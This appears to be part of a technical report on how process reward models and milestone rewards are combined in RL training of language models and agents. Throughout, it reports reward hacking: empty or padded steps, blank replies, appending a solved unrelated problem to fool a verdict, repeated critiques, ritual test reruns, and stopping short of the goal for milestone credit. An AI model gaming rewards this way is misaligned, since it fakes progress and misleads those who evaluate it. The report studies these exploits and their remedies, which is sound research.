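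If a program checks the final answer and the result replaces the last estimate, e_T becomes zero and the errors cancel over the whole solution. But an update that credits each step separately still gives an overrated step too much credit. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the trained model limit their method. They suggest running the prover's rollouts during training instead, which would avoid those errors but not the noise from using only a few rollouts.

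## How step scores are added up

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, and the trainer then combines those scores into a reward. Even when every step score is fair, some ways of combining them reward a policy for adding pointless steps, and most can reward it for never giving an answer.

### Three solutions under five rules

Suppose a PRM judges each step on its own merits, from 0 to 1, so that a valid step after a mistake still scores well. Three solutions to the same problem get these scores:

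- A has six steps and one error: 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9.
- B has ten empty steps, such as "Let's consider this carefully", at 0.9 each, and gives no answer.
- C is correct and has five steps at 0.85 each.

| Rule | A (one error) | B (no answer) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.60 | 9.00 | 4.25 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
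| Differences | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum and the last score put A above C, even though A contains a mistake. The mean and the minimum put C above A. B comes first under all four rules (tied with A on the last score) because an empty step contains no error.

The difference rule rewards each step by the change in score from the previous step. If the trainer sets the score to zero before the first step and again after the last, the changes cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and all three solutions total zero. The ranking then depends only on the outcome reward, which puts C first. Without the reset at the end, each solution's total equals the score of its final step, and C ranks last again.

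Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores when they chose among finished solutions. By this method, C ranks first with 0.44, ahead of B with 0.35 and A with 0.10. B loses to C only because it is long, and a solution with just one empty step would beat both with 0.9.

Adding an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer raises C's sum to 5.25, which is still below B's. The reward does put C first under the mean, minimum and last-score rules, because none of those scores exceeds 1 before the reward is added. But it helps only if some attempt at the problem succeeds. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains seven like A, one like B and none like C. Under the minimum rule, GRPO gives B an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, so the policy learns to write empty steps on its hardest problems.

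### Clip and Delta, two early remedies

The danger of summing step scores was already clear in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), in which Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The model received 5 for a correct answer and, whether or not the answer was correct, the sum of its PRM scores. With these weights, C would earn 9.25 and B 9.00, so an eleventh empty step would put B ahead.

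The trained policy went much further when asked for the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), then single words and an emoji. The PRM gave the step "nothing" only 0.13, which is reasonable for a useless step. But each such step still added to the total, which reached 146.42.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score p and cuts off anything above zero:

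reward = min(p − η, 0).

When η is 0.8, A earns −0.6 and B and C both earn 0, so extra steps no longer help and the outcome reward separates B from C. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, though, because at 0.9 C loses 0.05 on each of its five correct steps and falls behind B before the outcome reward is added.

*Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing from the PRM. When these rewards are added up, everything cancels except the first step's score, so the totals are 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.85 for C, plus the outcome reward, instead of the three zeros under the difference rule above.

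The return from any later step is also that step's own score plus the outcome reward. An empty step scored 0.9 therefore still gets more credit than a harder step scored 0.8, but adding more empty steps doesn't increase the return.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Outcome only | 30.6% |
| Outcome and summed PRM scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
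| Outcome and Clip | 30.3% |
| Outcome and Delta | 30.7% |
| Outcome, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but together they added less than one percentage point to what the outcome reward achieved alone. On the strongest model in the study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, training with both raised MATH accuracy only from 83.30% to 83.38% when the model always chose its likeliest next token. (With random sampling the gain was much larger, mainly because the original model tended to produce strange characters.)

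### PURE and the minimum rule

Cheng and colleagues noticed a mismatch between two uses of PRMs. When a PRM selects the best of several finished solutions, trainers often judge each solution by its worst step, but ordinary reinforcement learning adds the steps up. Their method, PURE, uses the worst step in training too. If step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

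The steps up to and including the worst one share its score, because they led the policy to it. Later steps get no credit or blame.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues change the scores and then add them up as usual. Each score rᵢ becomes

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

The fraction is a softmax weight, which is largest for the lowest score. A lower temperature T gives the worst step more weight. For solution A with T at 0.1, the weight on the faulty step is about 0.994 and the transformed scores add up to 0.204, close to the minimum of 0.2. With T at 1, they add up to 0.69, much closer to the mean.

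In the researchers' training example, described earlier, the sum favoured planning over solving. It gave the first planning step a return of +2.54, while the returns for the six working steps ran from −0.17 down to −1.24. Under the minimum rule (with T at 1), every return is negative, between −0.05 and −0.32, and the first wrong step gets the largest penalty.

In training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, summing the step scores caused training to collapse at step 25, even when some problems also had verifiable rewards. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training with the minimum rule stayed stable for more than 200 steps and needed about 30% as many steps as verifiable rewards to reach the same accuracy. But when the PRM provided the only reward, hacking appeared at step 270, and the PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply.

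Combining the PRM with verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems (about 800 of 8,000) gave the best results. The table shows the average accuracy of each run's best checkpoint on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Verifiable rewards only | PRM, with verifiable rewards on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
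| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The combined reward scored highest for all three models, but its 53.3% average depends heavily on one benchmark. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, it scored 82.5% and the other two rewards each scored 60%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the combined reward averaged 46.0%, the PRM alone 45.4% and verifiable rewards alone 45.3%. The evidence that the minimum rule prevents an early collapse is much stronger than the evidence that combining the rewards adds five points.

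### Planning without solving, one giant step and empty replies

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies exploited the PRM, each with a different cause.

Summing the step scores produced policies that planned solutions without carrying them out. Given a trigonometry problem, one such policy listed seven steps, from rewriting the terms to "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", but computed nothing. Each step was sensible advice, so a PRM was unlikely to give it a low score, and the policy avoided calculations where it might make a mistake. The minimum rule removed this exploit in the experiments.

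The second exploit was to write the whole solution as a single step. It resulted from how one version of PURE applied the *baseline*, the typical reward that a trainer subtracts to see how an attempt compares with others. The trainers subtracted the other attempts' average reward per step from every step. If that average is 0.2, a solution that earns 0.8 over four steps totals 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0 after the subtraction. The same 0.8 becomes 0.6 if earned in one step and −0.8 if spread over eight.

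The software used blank lines to separate steps, so the policy stopped leaving them. In one example, the policy had to find the median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It placed the corners wrongly and got √545 instead of 30, all within a single step, so the PRM could no longer show where the mistake was. The researchers fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum permitted length, which is the same for every attempt.

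Empty replies were the most common exploit when the PRM provided the only reward. The policy answered problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. These replies are shorter versions of solution B, and they resemble the output of the policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained, which began every solution and then stopped. The PRM scores each step using only the question and the text so far, so the score can't reflect that nothing follows. The minimum rule doesn't help, because a reply with one harmless step has no bad step to lower its score.

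Verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems kept this exploit out of PURE's main runs, but they may not always be enough. A reward of 1 on a tenth of the problems adds at most 0.1 per problem on average, so an empty reply still has the higher expected reward if the PRM scores it more than 0.1 above the policy's usual solutions. In that case, the verifiable rewards may only keep the policy from discovering empty replies.

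### The same rule with different PRMs

Cheng and colleagues call hacking inevitable when the PRM provides the only reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* qualifies this claim, using PURE's code and minimum rule with two PRMs built on the same model and trained on the same solutions. One PRM learned from human marks, and the other from the probabilities that a language model assigned to each step being correct, without human marks or known answers.

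With the human-marked PRM, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. With the unsupervised PRM, both runs finished with no sign of hacking, and the 7-billion-parameter policy reached 82.9% on a 500-problem MATH test, compared with 80.1% when trained with verifiable rewards. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, however, policies learned to exploit both PRMs before training ended. The researchers have not fully explained why the unsupervised PRM was more robust. Every run used the same minimum rule, so that rule alone doesn't determine whether a run collapses.

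Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared two rules more directly in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical exam questions, using scores from a medical PRM and no known answers. They ran the training twice with the same settings, once with the minimum step score as the reward and once with the mean.

When the reward was the minimum of the step scores, accuracy rose 8.5 percentage points above the untrained model's, and the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75. When the reward was the mean, it climbed to nearly 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below where it started, which clearly fits this report's definition of decoupling.

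The researchers attribute the difference to padding. Adding eleven more steps scored at 0.9 to solution A would raise its mean above C's 0.85 without fixing the mistake. Its minimum would stay at 0.2 no matter how many steps were added.

The minimum alone was not enough to handle solutions like B, though. Fan, Pu and colleagues found that training could still favour high-scoring reasoning with no usable answer, so they gave zero reward to any response from which a program could not extract an answer. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it is weaker than gating, which rewards steps only when the outcome is judged successful. A policy could still pass the check by guessing.

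### Four rewards from one PRM

In ScalePRM, Rahman and colleagues trained a PRM that explains and marks each step before giving a yes-or-no verdict. They tried four ways of turning this output into a reward, and each led to a different exploit when they left out a safeguard.

| Reward | How it uses the PRM's output | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Pays 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no" | Appending a solved problem |
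| Verdict and step average | Gives 60% of the weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of correct steps | Splitting steps |
| Selective advantage | Uses the verdict, but updates only steps whose marks agree with it | Adding more and more steps |
| Global step reward | Gives 80% of the weight to the verdict and 20% to step marks divided by the number of steps | Writing a single step |

When trained on the plain verdict, the policy attempted its assigned problem and then added an unrelated one that it could solve. The PRM judged the solution to the second problem and approved the response. Reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one marked answer with nothing after it.

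Averaging the step scores rewarded the policy for splitting easy steps into smaller ones. A failed solution with four correct steps out of five earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the policy splits the correct steps until 19 out of 20 are correct, the reward rises to 0.38, even though the solution still contains the same mistake. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but took 39 steps later on, spreading simple additions over several lines.

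Selective advantage is meant to avoid penalising good steps in a failed solution or rewarding bad steps in a successful one. It depends on the PRM identifying the bad steps, but the PRM missed more of them as solutions got longer. Without a penalty for extra steps, solutions kept growing until the PRM marked so few steps incorrect that the selection had little effect.

With the global step reward, the policy instead learned to write its solution as one step, much like the policy in PURE that stopped leaving blank lines. Each step earned +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps, and the algorithm credited each step with its own reward plus those of all later steps. Before normalisation, five correct steps would get credits of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the policy wrote the same solution as one step, all of it would get a credit of 1.

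With the format requirement, training with the verdict reward gave the 47.4% average reported earlier, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. Those figures use one attempt per problem. Over 16 attempts per problem, which reduces the effect of chance, the averages were 45.2% and 41.4%. The PRM's written explanations seem to matter, because a version that marked the steps without explaining them reached only 44.1%.

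Selective advantage scored 44.0% on the three benchmarks used to compare the rewards, against 41.1% for the plain verdict. Adding step scores to a whole-solution verdict can therefore improve results, though two of the four methods used step scores without any gain. The global step reward did about as well as the verdict alone, and the step average did worst of the four.

### Repeated critiques

The same problems arise outside mathematics. For example, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026), a model that wrote critiques received its outcome reward for picking the better of two responses.

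The researchers first scored the model's critiques by *recall*, the share of a human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write as many critiques as possible. If a human made two points, a list of ten that included both would have perfect recall. The researchers then switched to the *F1 score*, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the model's critiques that match a human point. The list of ten has a precision of 0.2 and an F1 score of only 0.33.

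The model also got around this by repeating identical critiques, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. The researchers don't explain why repetition raised the score, but counting each copy as a separate match would raise it. One matching critique and one irrelevant one give a precision of 0.5. If the model writes the matching one nine times, the precision becomes 0.9.

To fix this, they instructed the language model that compares the critiques to look for repeated arguments first. A similar check failed for PURE, whose answer checker wrongly accepted repetitive solutions. Cheng and colleagues gave these solutions zero reward whenever a program detected the repetition, but the policy switched to near-synonyms that the program could not detect, and training still collapsed. A language model should recognise reworded arguments more often than a program that compares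 strings of text, but a policy can also search for wordings that the language model misses.

Another option is to change the weight of the process reward over time. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), researchers trained a video-editing agent with an outcome reward and a process reward for behaviour such as inspecting the video and reflecting on its work. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence until it ran out of permitted interactions, often without producing a final result.

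When the researchers reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, the decline was much less of a problem. The agent reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than with a fixed weight. Its average score on the first three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on outcomes alone, so the process reward had changed the agent's behavior more than its score.

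## Milestone rewards for agents on long tasks

When an agent works on a website or in a terminal, a program can check its progress, such as whether a page is open or a test passes. Designers can therefore reward milestones without using a process reward model (PRM) to score every step. Milestone rewards have raised success rates considerably on some long tasks. But if an agent keeps its milestone rewards when an attempt fails, it can sometimes earn the most reward by stopping short of the goal.

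### How designers define and check milestones

MiRA, the milestone method from Google DeepMind, splits each web task into subgoals, usually four. One task is to ask a sports forum for running shoes under $100. Its subgoals are opening the forum, starting a new post, writing the title and text, and submitting the post. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the subgoals and checks after each step which ones the agent has completed.

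Simulated households allow simpler checks. BEACON, the method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), detects milestones in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, by matching the simulation's replies. A message that the agent has picked up an object or finished heating it counts as a milestone. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the milestones are page changes that bring the agent closer to the right product. ScienceWorld, which simulates school experiments, reports its own subgoals.

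In coding, a designer can reward the share of tests that pass. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work into stages, each with conditions that must hold when the agent leaves it. A program checks the conditions it can decide directly, and a language model judges the rest.

A program that reads a simulator's output is harder to fool than a language model judge, but it confirms only that an event happened. For example, an agent can reach the milestone of filling in an expense form even if it enters the wrong amount.

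### The safe policy and the bold policy

Suppose the expense agent earns a reward of 1 for a completed claim, plus a weight w times the fraction of four milestones it reaches. The milestones are logging in, opening a claim, entering the expenses and submitting. The agent keeps the milestone reward even if the claim is never completed.

The website offers two ways to enter expenses. A safe policy types them into a form, which always works, but it can't get past a currency check on the last page. It reaches three of the four milestones every time and never finishes. A bold policy uploads a spreadsheet from the home page instead. The upload completes the whole claim 10% of the time and otherwise crashes the session, leaving the agent with one milestone. The expected rewards are

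safe: 0.75w

bold: 0.1 × (1 + w) + 0.9 × 0.25w = 0.1 + 0.325w.

The safe policy earns more reward once w exceeds 0.1/0.425, or about 0.235. At a weight of 0.3, it earns 0.225 and the bold policy earns 0.198. Training that moves the agent from the bold policy to the safe one raises its average share of milestones from 32.5% to 75% and lowers its success rate from 10% to zero. This decoupling happens even though the task requires every milestone.

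The threshold depends heavily on how often the bold policy succeeds. If its success rate is p and everything else stays the same, the threshold is p / (0.5 − 0.75p).

| Success rate of the bold policy | Weight above which the safe policy earns more |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 1.09 |
| 50% | 4.00 |

Designers need milestone rewards most when success is rare, but that is also when even a small weight on those rewards is enough to favour the safe policy. A weight that is harmless late in training may therefore be far too large at the start, when the agent rarely succeeds.

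This reward resembles potential-based shaping, with w times the share of milestones reached as the potential, except that the potential doesn't return to zero when an attempt ends. If it did, and there were no discounting, the safe policy would gain w/4 three times and then lose 3w/4 on its last step. The bold policy's milestone rewards would also cancel, leaving it with 0.1 from its successes, so it would score higher than the safe policy at any weight.

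### How well MiRA's subgoals predict success

Wang and colleagues, who developed MiRA, give Gemini 2.5 Pro the task, a picture of the starting page and two worked examples for each type of website. They shuffle the examples so that the model focuses on what the task means instead of copying a fixed sequence of actions.

They then checked the subgoals against the final results of a MiRA-trained agent. When the agent completed all four subgoals, it succeeded 79% of the time. It completed all four in only 60% of its successful attempts, because it sometimes took another valid route or the checker missed a subgoal. Success became more likely with each additional subgoal completed. If we pick one successful and one failed attempt at random, the successful one has the higher share of completed subgoals about 84% of the time (counting ties as half).

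When there are more subgoals, completing all of them is better evidence of success, but more successful attempts miss at least one. With six subgoals, 56% of successful attempts completed them all, and 85% of attempts that completed them all succeeded. This second rate also varied by agent. With the same subgoals and checker, it was 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training also changes the agent, so a designer can't assume that an earlier calibration will still hold.

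Good calibration doesn't prevent the reward from favouring the safe policy either. In the expense example, every attempt by the bold policy either reaches all four milestones and succeeds or reaches one and fails. A designer who collected only those attempts would find that milestones predict success perfectly, yet the reward would still favour the safe policy at any weight above 0.235.

### The potential critic and its missing guarantee

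MiRA rewards the four subgoals indirectly, through a second network called the *potential critic*. This network predicts progress on a scale from 0 to 1 from the task and the agent's actions so far. Its training labels rise in a straight line between subgoals. If an agent completes the second of four subgoals at step 3 and the third at step 7, the label at step 5 is halfway between 0.5 and 0.75, or 0.625. The labels reach 1 only at the end of the attempt, even if the agent completed the final subgoal earlier, so that closing actions such as checking a form also count as progress.

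Wang and colleagues trained the critic only on successful attempts, and for the first round they kept only those with fewer than 15 steps and no long loops. They wanted progress to mean movement along routes that lead to success. But this left out promising attempts that stall at the last step, so training did little to teach the critic to give them low scores.

The reward for each step is

r′ = r + α × [P(s′) − P(s)],

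where r is 1 if a separate judge accepts the final result and 0 otherwise, P is the critic's prediction and α is the weight, set to 0.3. The researchers write that the classical policy-invariance result "does *not* apply" to this objective. The reward uses a plain difference although the agent discounts later rewards by 0.9 per step. In addition, the network that predicts the return learns only from final outcomes, so it doesn't subtract the progress rewards that the policy can expect. The published training algorithm also has no step that returns the potential to zero at the end.

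Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) wrote in the March version of *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that using milestones only as auxiliary rewards guaranteed that they would not bias the agent against its real objective. In the November version, they drop this guarantee and warn that the progress reward can change the policy the agent learns.

Discounting also makes progress rewards with a weight of 0.3 count for more relative to the final reward, because they arrive earlier. A typical MiRA attempt takes 11 actions. At the first action, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If progress rises evenly over the attempt, the progress rewards are worth about 0.19 at that point, more than half as much. At a weight of 0.8, they would be worth about 0.50, more than the reward for success.

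### What MiRA gained

The researchers tested MiRA on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a map. Using Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, MiRA succeeded on 43.0% of tasks. WebRL, an earlier method, succeeded on 35.1%, or about 13 fewer tasks, with the same model, starting point and amount of training.

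The milestones seem to account for most of this gain, because removing the potential critic brought the success rate back down to about 35%. Success rates improved most on the administration pages and the code-hosting site, where tasks follow a strict order, and did not improve on the map tasks. On the full set of 812 WebArena tasks, MiRA scored 30.4% and WebRL 24.0%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were closer, at 41.2% and 38.8%, each with a standard error of more than one point.

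MiRA also changed how the agent fails. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, it reduced the rate of getting stuck midway from about 33% to 21%, but wrong terminations, where the agent ends the task with an incorrect result, rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues saw a similar rise in all the agents they trained. They attribute it partly to the judge that supplies the outcome reward, which often accepts an attempt because it ended on the right page, without checking the answer. More accurate milestones would not fix errors that come from the outcome reward.

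### The weight sweep and its untested explanation

In a separate set of runs, the researchers varied the weight α.

| Weight on progress | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.5% |
| 0.3 | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.5% |
| 0.8 | 25.5% |

(The 36.4% comes from a different training set-up from the 43.0% in the main result, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in success at high weights to overfitting to subgoals, where the agent pursues progress instead of finishing the task. The safe-and-bold example predicts this behavior. For the explanation to hold, subgoal completion must stay high or rise while success falls, but they report only success for the sweep. They plot subgoal completion for the main run, where it improves along with success, but not for the higher weights.

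The sweep shows that too much milestone reward hurts performance, but it doesn't yet show that subgoal completion separates from final success. If subgoal completion also fell at the larger weights, the policy just learned less well. A larger weight amplifies every error in the critic's predictions, which could make training worse without teaching the agent to stop before finishing the task.

Some of the differences are also small. All five percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 165 tasks. If there were 165 tasks, the results for weights of 0 and 0.1 differ by a single task. Chance could easily move a result by three or four points, so the drop from 30.9% to 28.5% means little, but the drop from 36.4% to 25.5% is harder to attribute to chance.

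### BEACON compares attempts between milestones

BEACON cuts each attempt into segments that end at milestones. If an agent reaches a milestone at step t_k, an earlier step t in the same segment earns

R × 0.95^(t_k − t),

where R is the milestone reward. Steps after the last milestone earn nothing. The method then compares each step's reward with the average reward per step in that segment, taken over all attempts that reached the same milestone. It adds this comparison to the usual GRPO advantage, which depends only on the final outcome.

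Suppose R is 1 and two attempts reach the same milestone, one in 2 steps and the other in 10. Their average rewards per step are 0.975 and 0.802, so the baseline is about 0.889. The final step of each segment gets an advantage of +0.11, while the first step of the 10-step segment gets −0.26, so the policy learns to take shorter routes between milestones. A mistake late in the task doesn't count against a good early segment.

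Wang, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on all three simulations.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| BEACON without the outcome advantage | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| BEACON with randomly placed milestones | 74.2% | 57.6% |

On the longest household tasks, BEACON reached 92.9% and GRPO 53.5%. Random milestones gave almost no gain, which suggests that the content of the milestones matters, not just the frequency of feedback. All runs used one random seed, but most of these gaps are too large for that to be the main concern.

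The third row shows how much the household agent depended on the outcome. The researchers suggest that some actions in ALFWorld reach a milestone but lead to failure later, whereas in WebShop reaching milestones usually means getting closer to the right purchase. Another possible cause is that the formula compares only attempts that reached a given milestone, so without the outcome advantage BEACON never compares reaching a milestone with missing it. The agent may have reached fewer milestones as well as finishing fewer tasks, but as with MiRA's sweep, the paper gives only the success rate for this variant.

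The evidence is better for the complete method. By the end of training, 39% of attempts with GRPO reached at least one milestone but failed the task, compared with 13% with BEACON. An agent that was learning to collect milestones and stop would have raised that percentage.

### MileGPO infers milestones from successful attempts

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds milestones in the agent's own attempts instead of defining them in advance. It merges eight attempts at a task into a map of the situations the agent visited, then picks candidate milestones from the situations that the successful attempts passed through. A candidate scores higher if attempts that visited it succeeded more often than the group as a whole, if it appears in many successful attempts, and if it has many connections on the map. Situations that recur only in failed attempts become "traps", and the agent loses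 reward for moving towards them.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. All eight visit the login page, so visiting it doesn't help predict success. Three visit the final review page, and two of those succeed. Their success rate is 67%, compared with 25% for all eight, so the review page is the better milestone.

MileGPO then checks whether the step into each candidate shortened the route to the goal, and whether that step led to success more often than other actions from the same place. It gives more weight to candidates that pass.

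The reward counts movement towards a milestone and ignores movement away from it, so Qian and colleagues call it a one-sided credit rule and not policy-invariant shaping. In the waypoint example, the trainer made a similar change by replacing negative rewards with zero, which let the agent gain reward by looping. MileGPO is less prone to this problem because it doesn't add these rewards up over an attempt. It compares each action only with other actions from the same situation, and a separate term favours actions that lead closer to the goal.

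With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, MileGPO succeeded on 94.6% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 91.5% for GraphGPO, a method that uses the same map without milestones. On WebShop, MileGPO scored 78.6% and GraphGPO 74.8%. The GraphGPO scores come from the MileGPO researchers' own runs. GraphGPO's developers had reported 78.65% on WebShop, almost the same as MileGPO's score, so the gain there is doubtful. It is also unclear from these figures whether MileGPO is better than BEACON, because BEACON trained for half as many iterations.

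A situation isn't worth rewarding just because successful runs pass through it. When the researchers gave every candidate milestone the same weight and removed the local checks, the success rate fell to 89.7% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, slightly below their runs with no milestones.

MileGPO needs a successful attempt to find a milestone, so unlike MiRA and BEACON, it can't reward progress in a group where every attempt fails. This makes it less likely to teach an agent to stop at the third milestone, but also less helpful on the tasks where outcome rewards are sparsest.

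### More frequent rewards have mixed effects

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) tested whether more frequent rewards help with the problem of sparse rewards. They varied how often a 7-billion-parameter model received a reward in TextWorld, a text adventure game. They trained the model with PPO, which uses an extra network to predict future reward, and with RLOO, which compares attempts with one another.

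| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (finishing only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

The untrained model succeeded 29% of the time, and PPO did no better than that in the middle setting. PPO's results fell there and then rose to their best with the most frequent rewards, so frequency alone doesn't predict performance well. RLOO improved as soon as there were intermediate rewards and then stayed level. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that designers should match the frequency of rewards to the algorithm, and they warn that poorly designed intermediate rewards can mislead the agent.

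The coding experiment looks more decisive. On SWE-Gym, a set of real programming tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 4% before training. Training with a reward only for passing every test left it at 4.2%, while rewarding the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. When language models wrote the tests used for the reward, the scores were only 7.2% and 9.3%.

However, the paper is inconsistent about what these percentages measure. The results table labels them success rates, but the description of the experiments defines SWE-Gym scores as the share of tests passed. If that definition is right, the reward and the evaluation measured the same thing, and the gain doesn't show that the agent fixed more bugs. Partial credit for tests can also reward a safe policy, because if nine of ten tests already pass, the agent can earn 0.9 by leaving the code alone.

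### Rerunning tests as a ritual

A milestone can also reward a procedure, such as testing a repair before submitting it. The agent may then learn to perform the procedure without achieving its purpose.

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, one kind of stage condition requires the agent to fix and retry repeatedly. A language model judges whether the condition is met, and an agent can pass by running the same test command several times without changing anything. The repeated runs give the agent no new information, but they look like persistent debugging in the record.

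Wang, Friedland and colleagues added a separate score for each tool call, which is −1 if a program detects a suspicious pattern and 0 otherwise. The patterns include consecutive repeated commands and commands that do nothing. Because the score is never positive, an agent can't earn anything from it by making extra calls that look good.

After a short training run with the penalty, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 49.4% after training without it. Without the penalty, the model repeated commands 66.8% more than the untrained model did and made 18.7% more tool calls than it did with the penalty. Many of the extra calls printed text, reread files or served as placeholders. With the penalty, this behaviour almost disappeared.

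The run without the penalty still scored 49.4%, above the untrained model's 44.0%, so it is only a partial case of decoupling. The agent learned both the ritual and some useful skills, and the ritual filled up its limited context. The penalty covers only patterns the designers thought of. An agent that varies its commands slightly could get past a check for exact repetition, much as the policy in PURE switched to near-synonyms.

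As a safeguard, stage rewards are kept small enough that every step in a successful attempt earns more than any step in a failed one, leaving aside penalised tool calls. A failed attempt scores −1, which a stage reward can change by at most 0.2, and a successful attempt scores 1, which a stage reward can change by at most 0.5. The trainer also uses stage rewards only when no attempts in a group succeed or at least 75% do.

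The bold policy succeeds 10% of the time, so about 97% of groups of 32 attempts contain a success, and the outcome alone would determine the rewards in nearly all groups. But an agent that already follows the safe policy never succeeds, so stage rewards apply to every group and can keep reinforcing the same unfinished work.

*Proof-of-Use* (2025) addresses the related problem of tool calls whose results go unused. Suppose the expense agent earns a reward for looking up an exchange rate. It can make the call and then enter the amount it would have entered anyway. The call is valid and made only once, so a check for repeated calls won't catch it. Even if the designer rewards the call only when the claim succeeds, the agent can collect the reward on any claim it could have completed without the lookup.

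### Choosing actions without training on the choice

A judgement of progress can also guide an agent without being used as a reward. In November, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues had one language model propose four or eight actions at each turn (*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, 2026). A second model picked the action it judged most likely to make genuine progress, and the agent carried out only that one.

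Choosing by apparent progress improved accuracy by 5–10% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of long computer tasks. The agents took fewer turns, repeated failed commands less often and did better at testing and debugging. Their behaviour improved even in failed attempts, so this reduced the kind of empty repetition that stage rewards encouraged in *Lean4AgenticRL*. But the choosing model was stronger than the proposing model, and a weaker choosing model might not help as much. On their own, the two proposing models solved about 47% and 73% of the tasks, and the two choosing models solved about 88% and 82%.

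Bhandari and colleagues also proved that selection does at least as well as the original policy if the chosen actions have a non-negative advantage on average. The advantage is measured under the original policy, and the average is taken over the situations that the selecting agent reaches. The second model can make some bad choices, as long as good ones outweigh them. The condition concerns the real chance of finishing the task, so it isn't enough for the chosen actions to look like progress.

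If the second model's judgement is flawed, training on it would make the resulting mistakes more and more common. Using it only to select actions keeps their rate the same however many tasks the agent attempts, as with best-of-N selection. That rate can still be high, because judging every turn gives a flaw many more chances to appear than judging one finished solution. Suppose the proposing model suggests a useless but impressive action once in a thousand samples, and the second model always selects it. With eight proposals per turn and 40 turns, the agent takes that action at least once in about 27% of attempts, compared with 4% without selection.

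## Making step rewards depend on the final outcome

The safe policy in the expense example earns all its reward in attempts that fail. *Gating* prevents this by giving step rewards only in attempts whose final outcome is judged successful. Other methods make step rewards depend on the outcome less directly, by changing how the trainer compares attempts or how a process reward model (PRM) learns.

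### The algebra of gating

Write O for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), S for a step score between 0 and 1, and w for the weight on that score. A gated reward is

R = O × (1 + wS).

A failed attempt earns no reward, even if its steps look good. The safe policy never submits a claim, so it earns zero at any weight w. The bold policy succeeds 10% of the time, so it earns 0.1 × (1 + w) on average.

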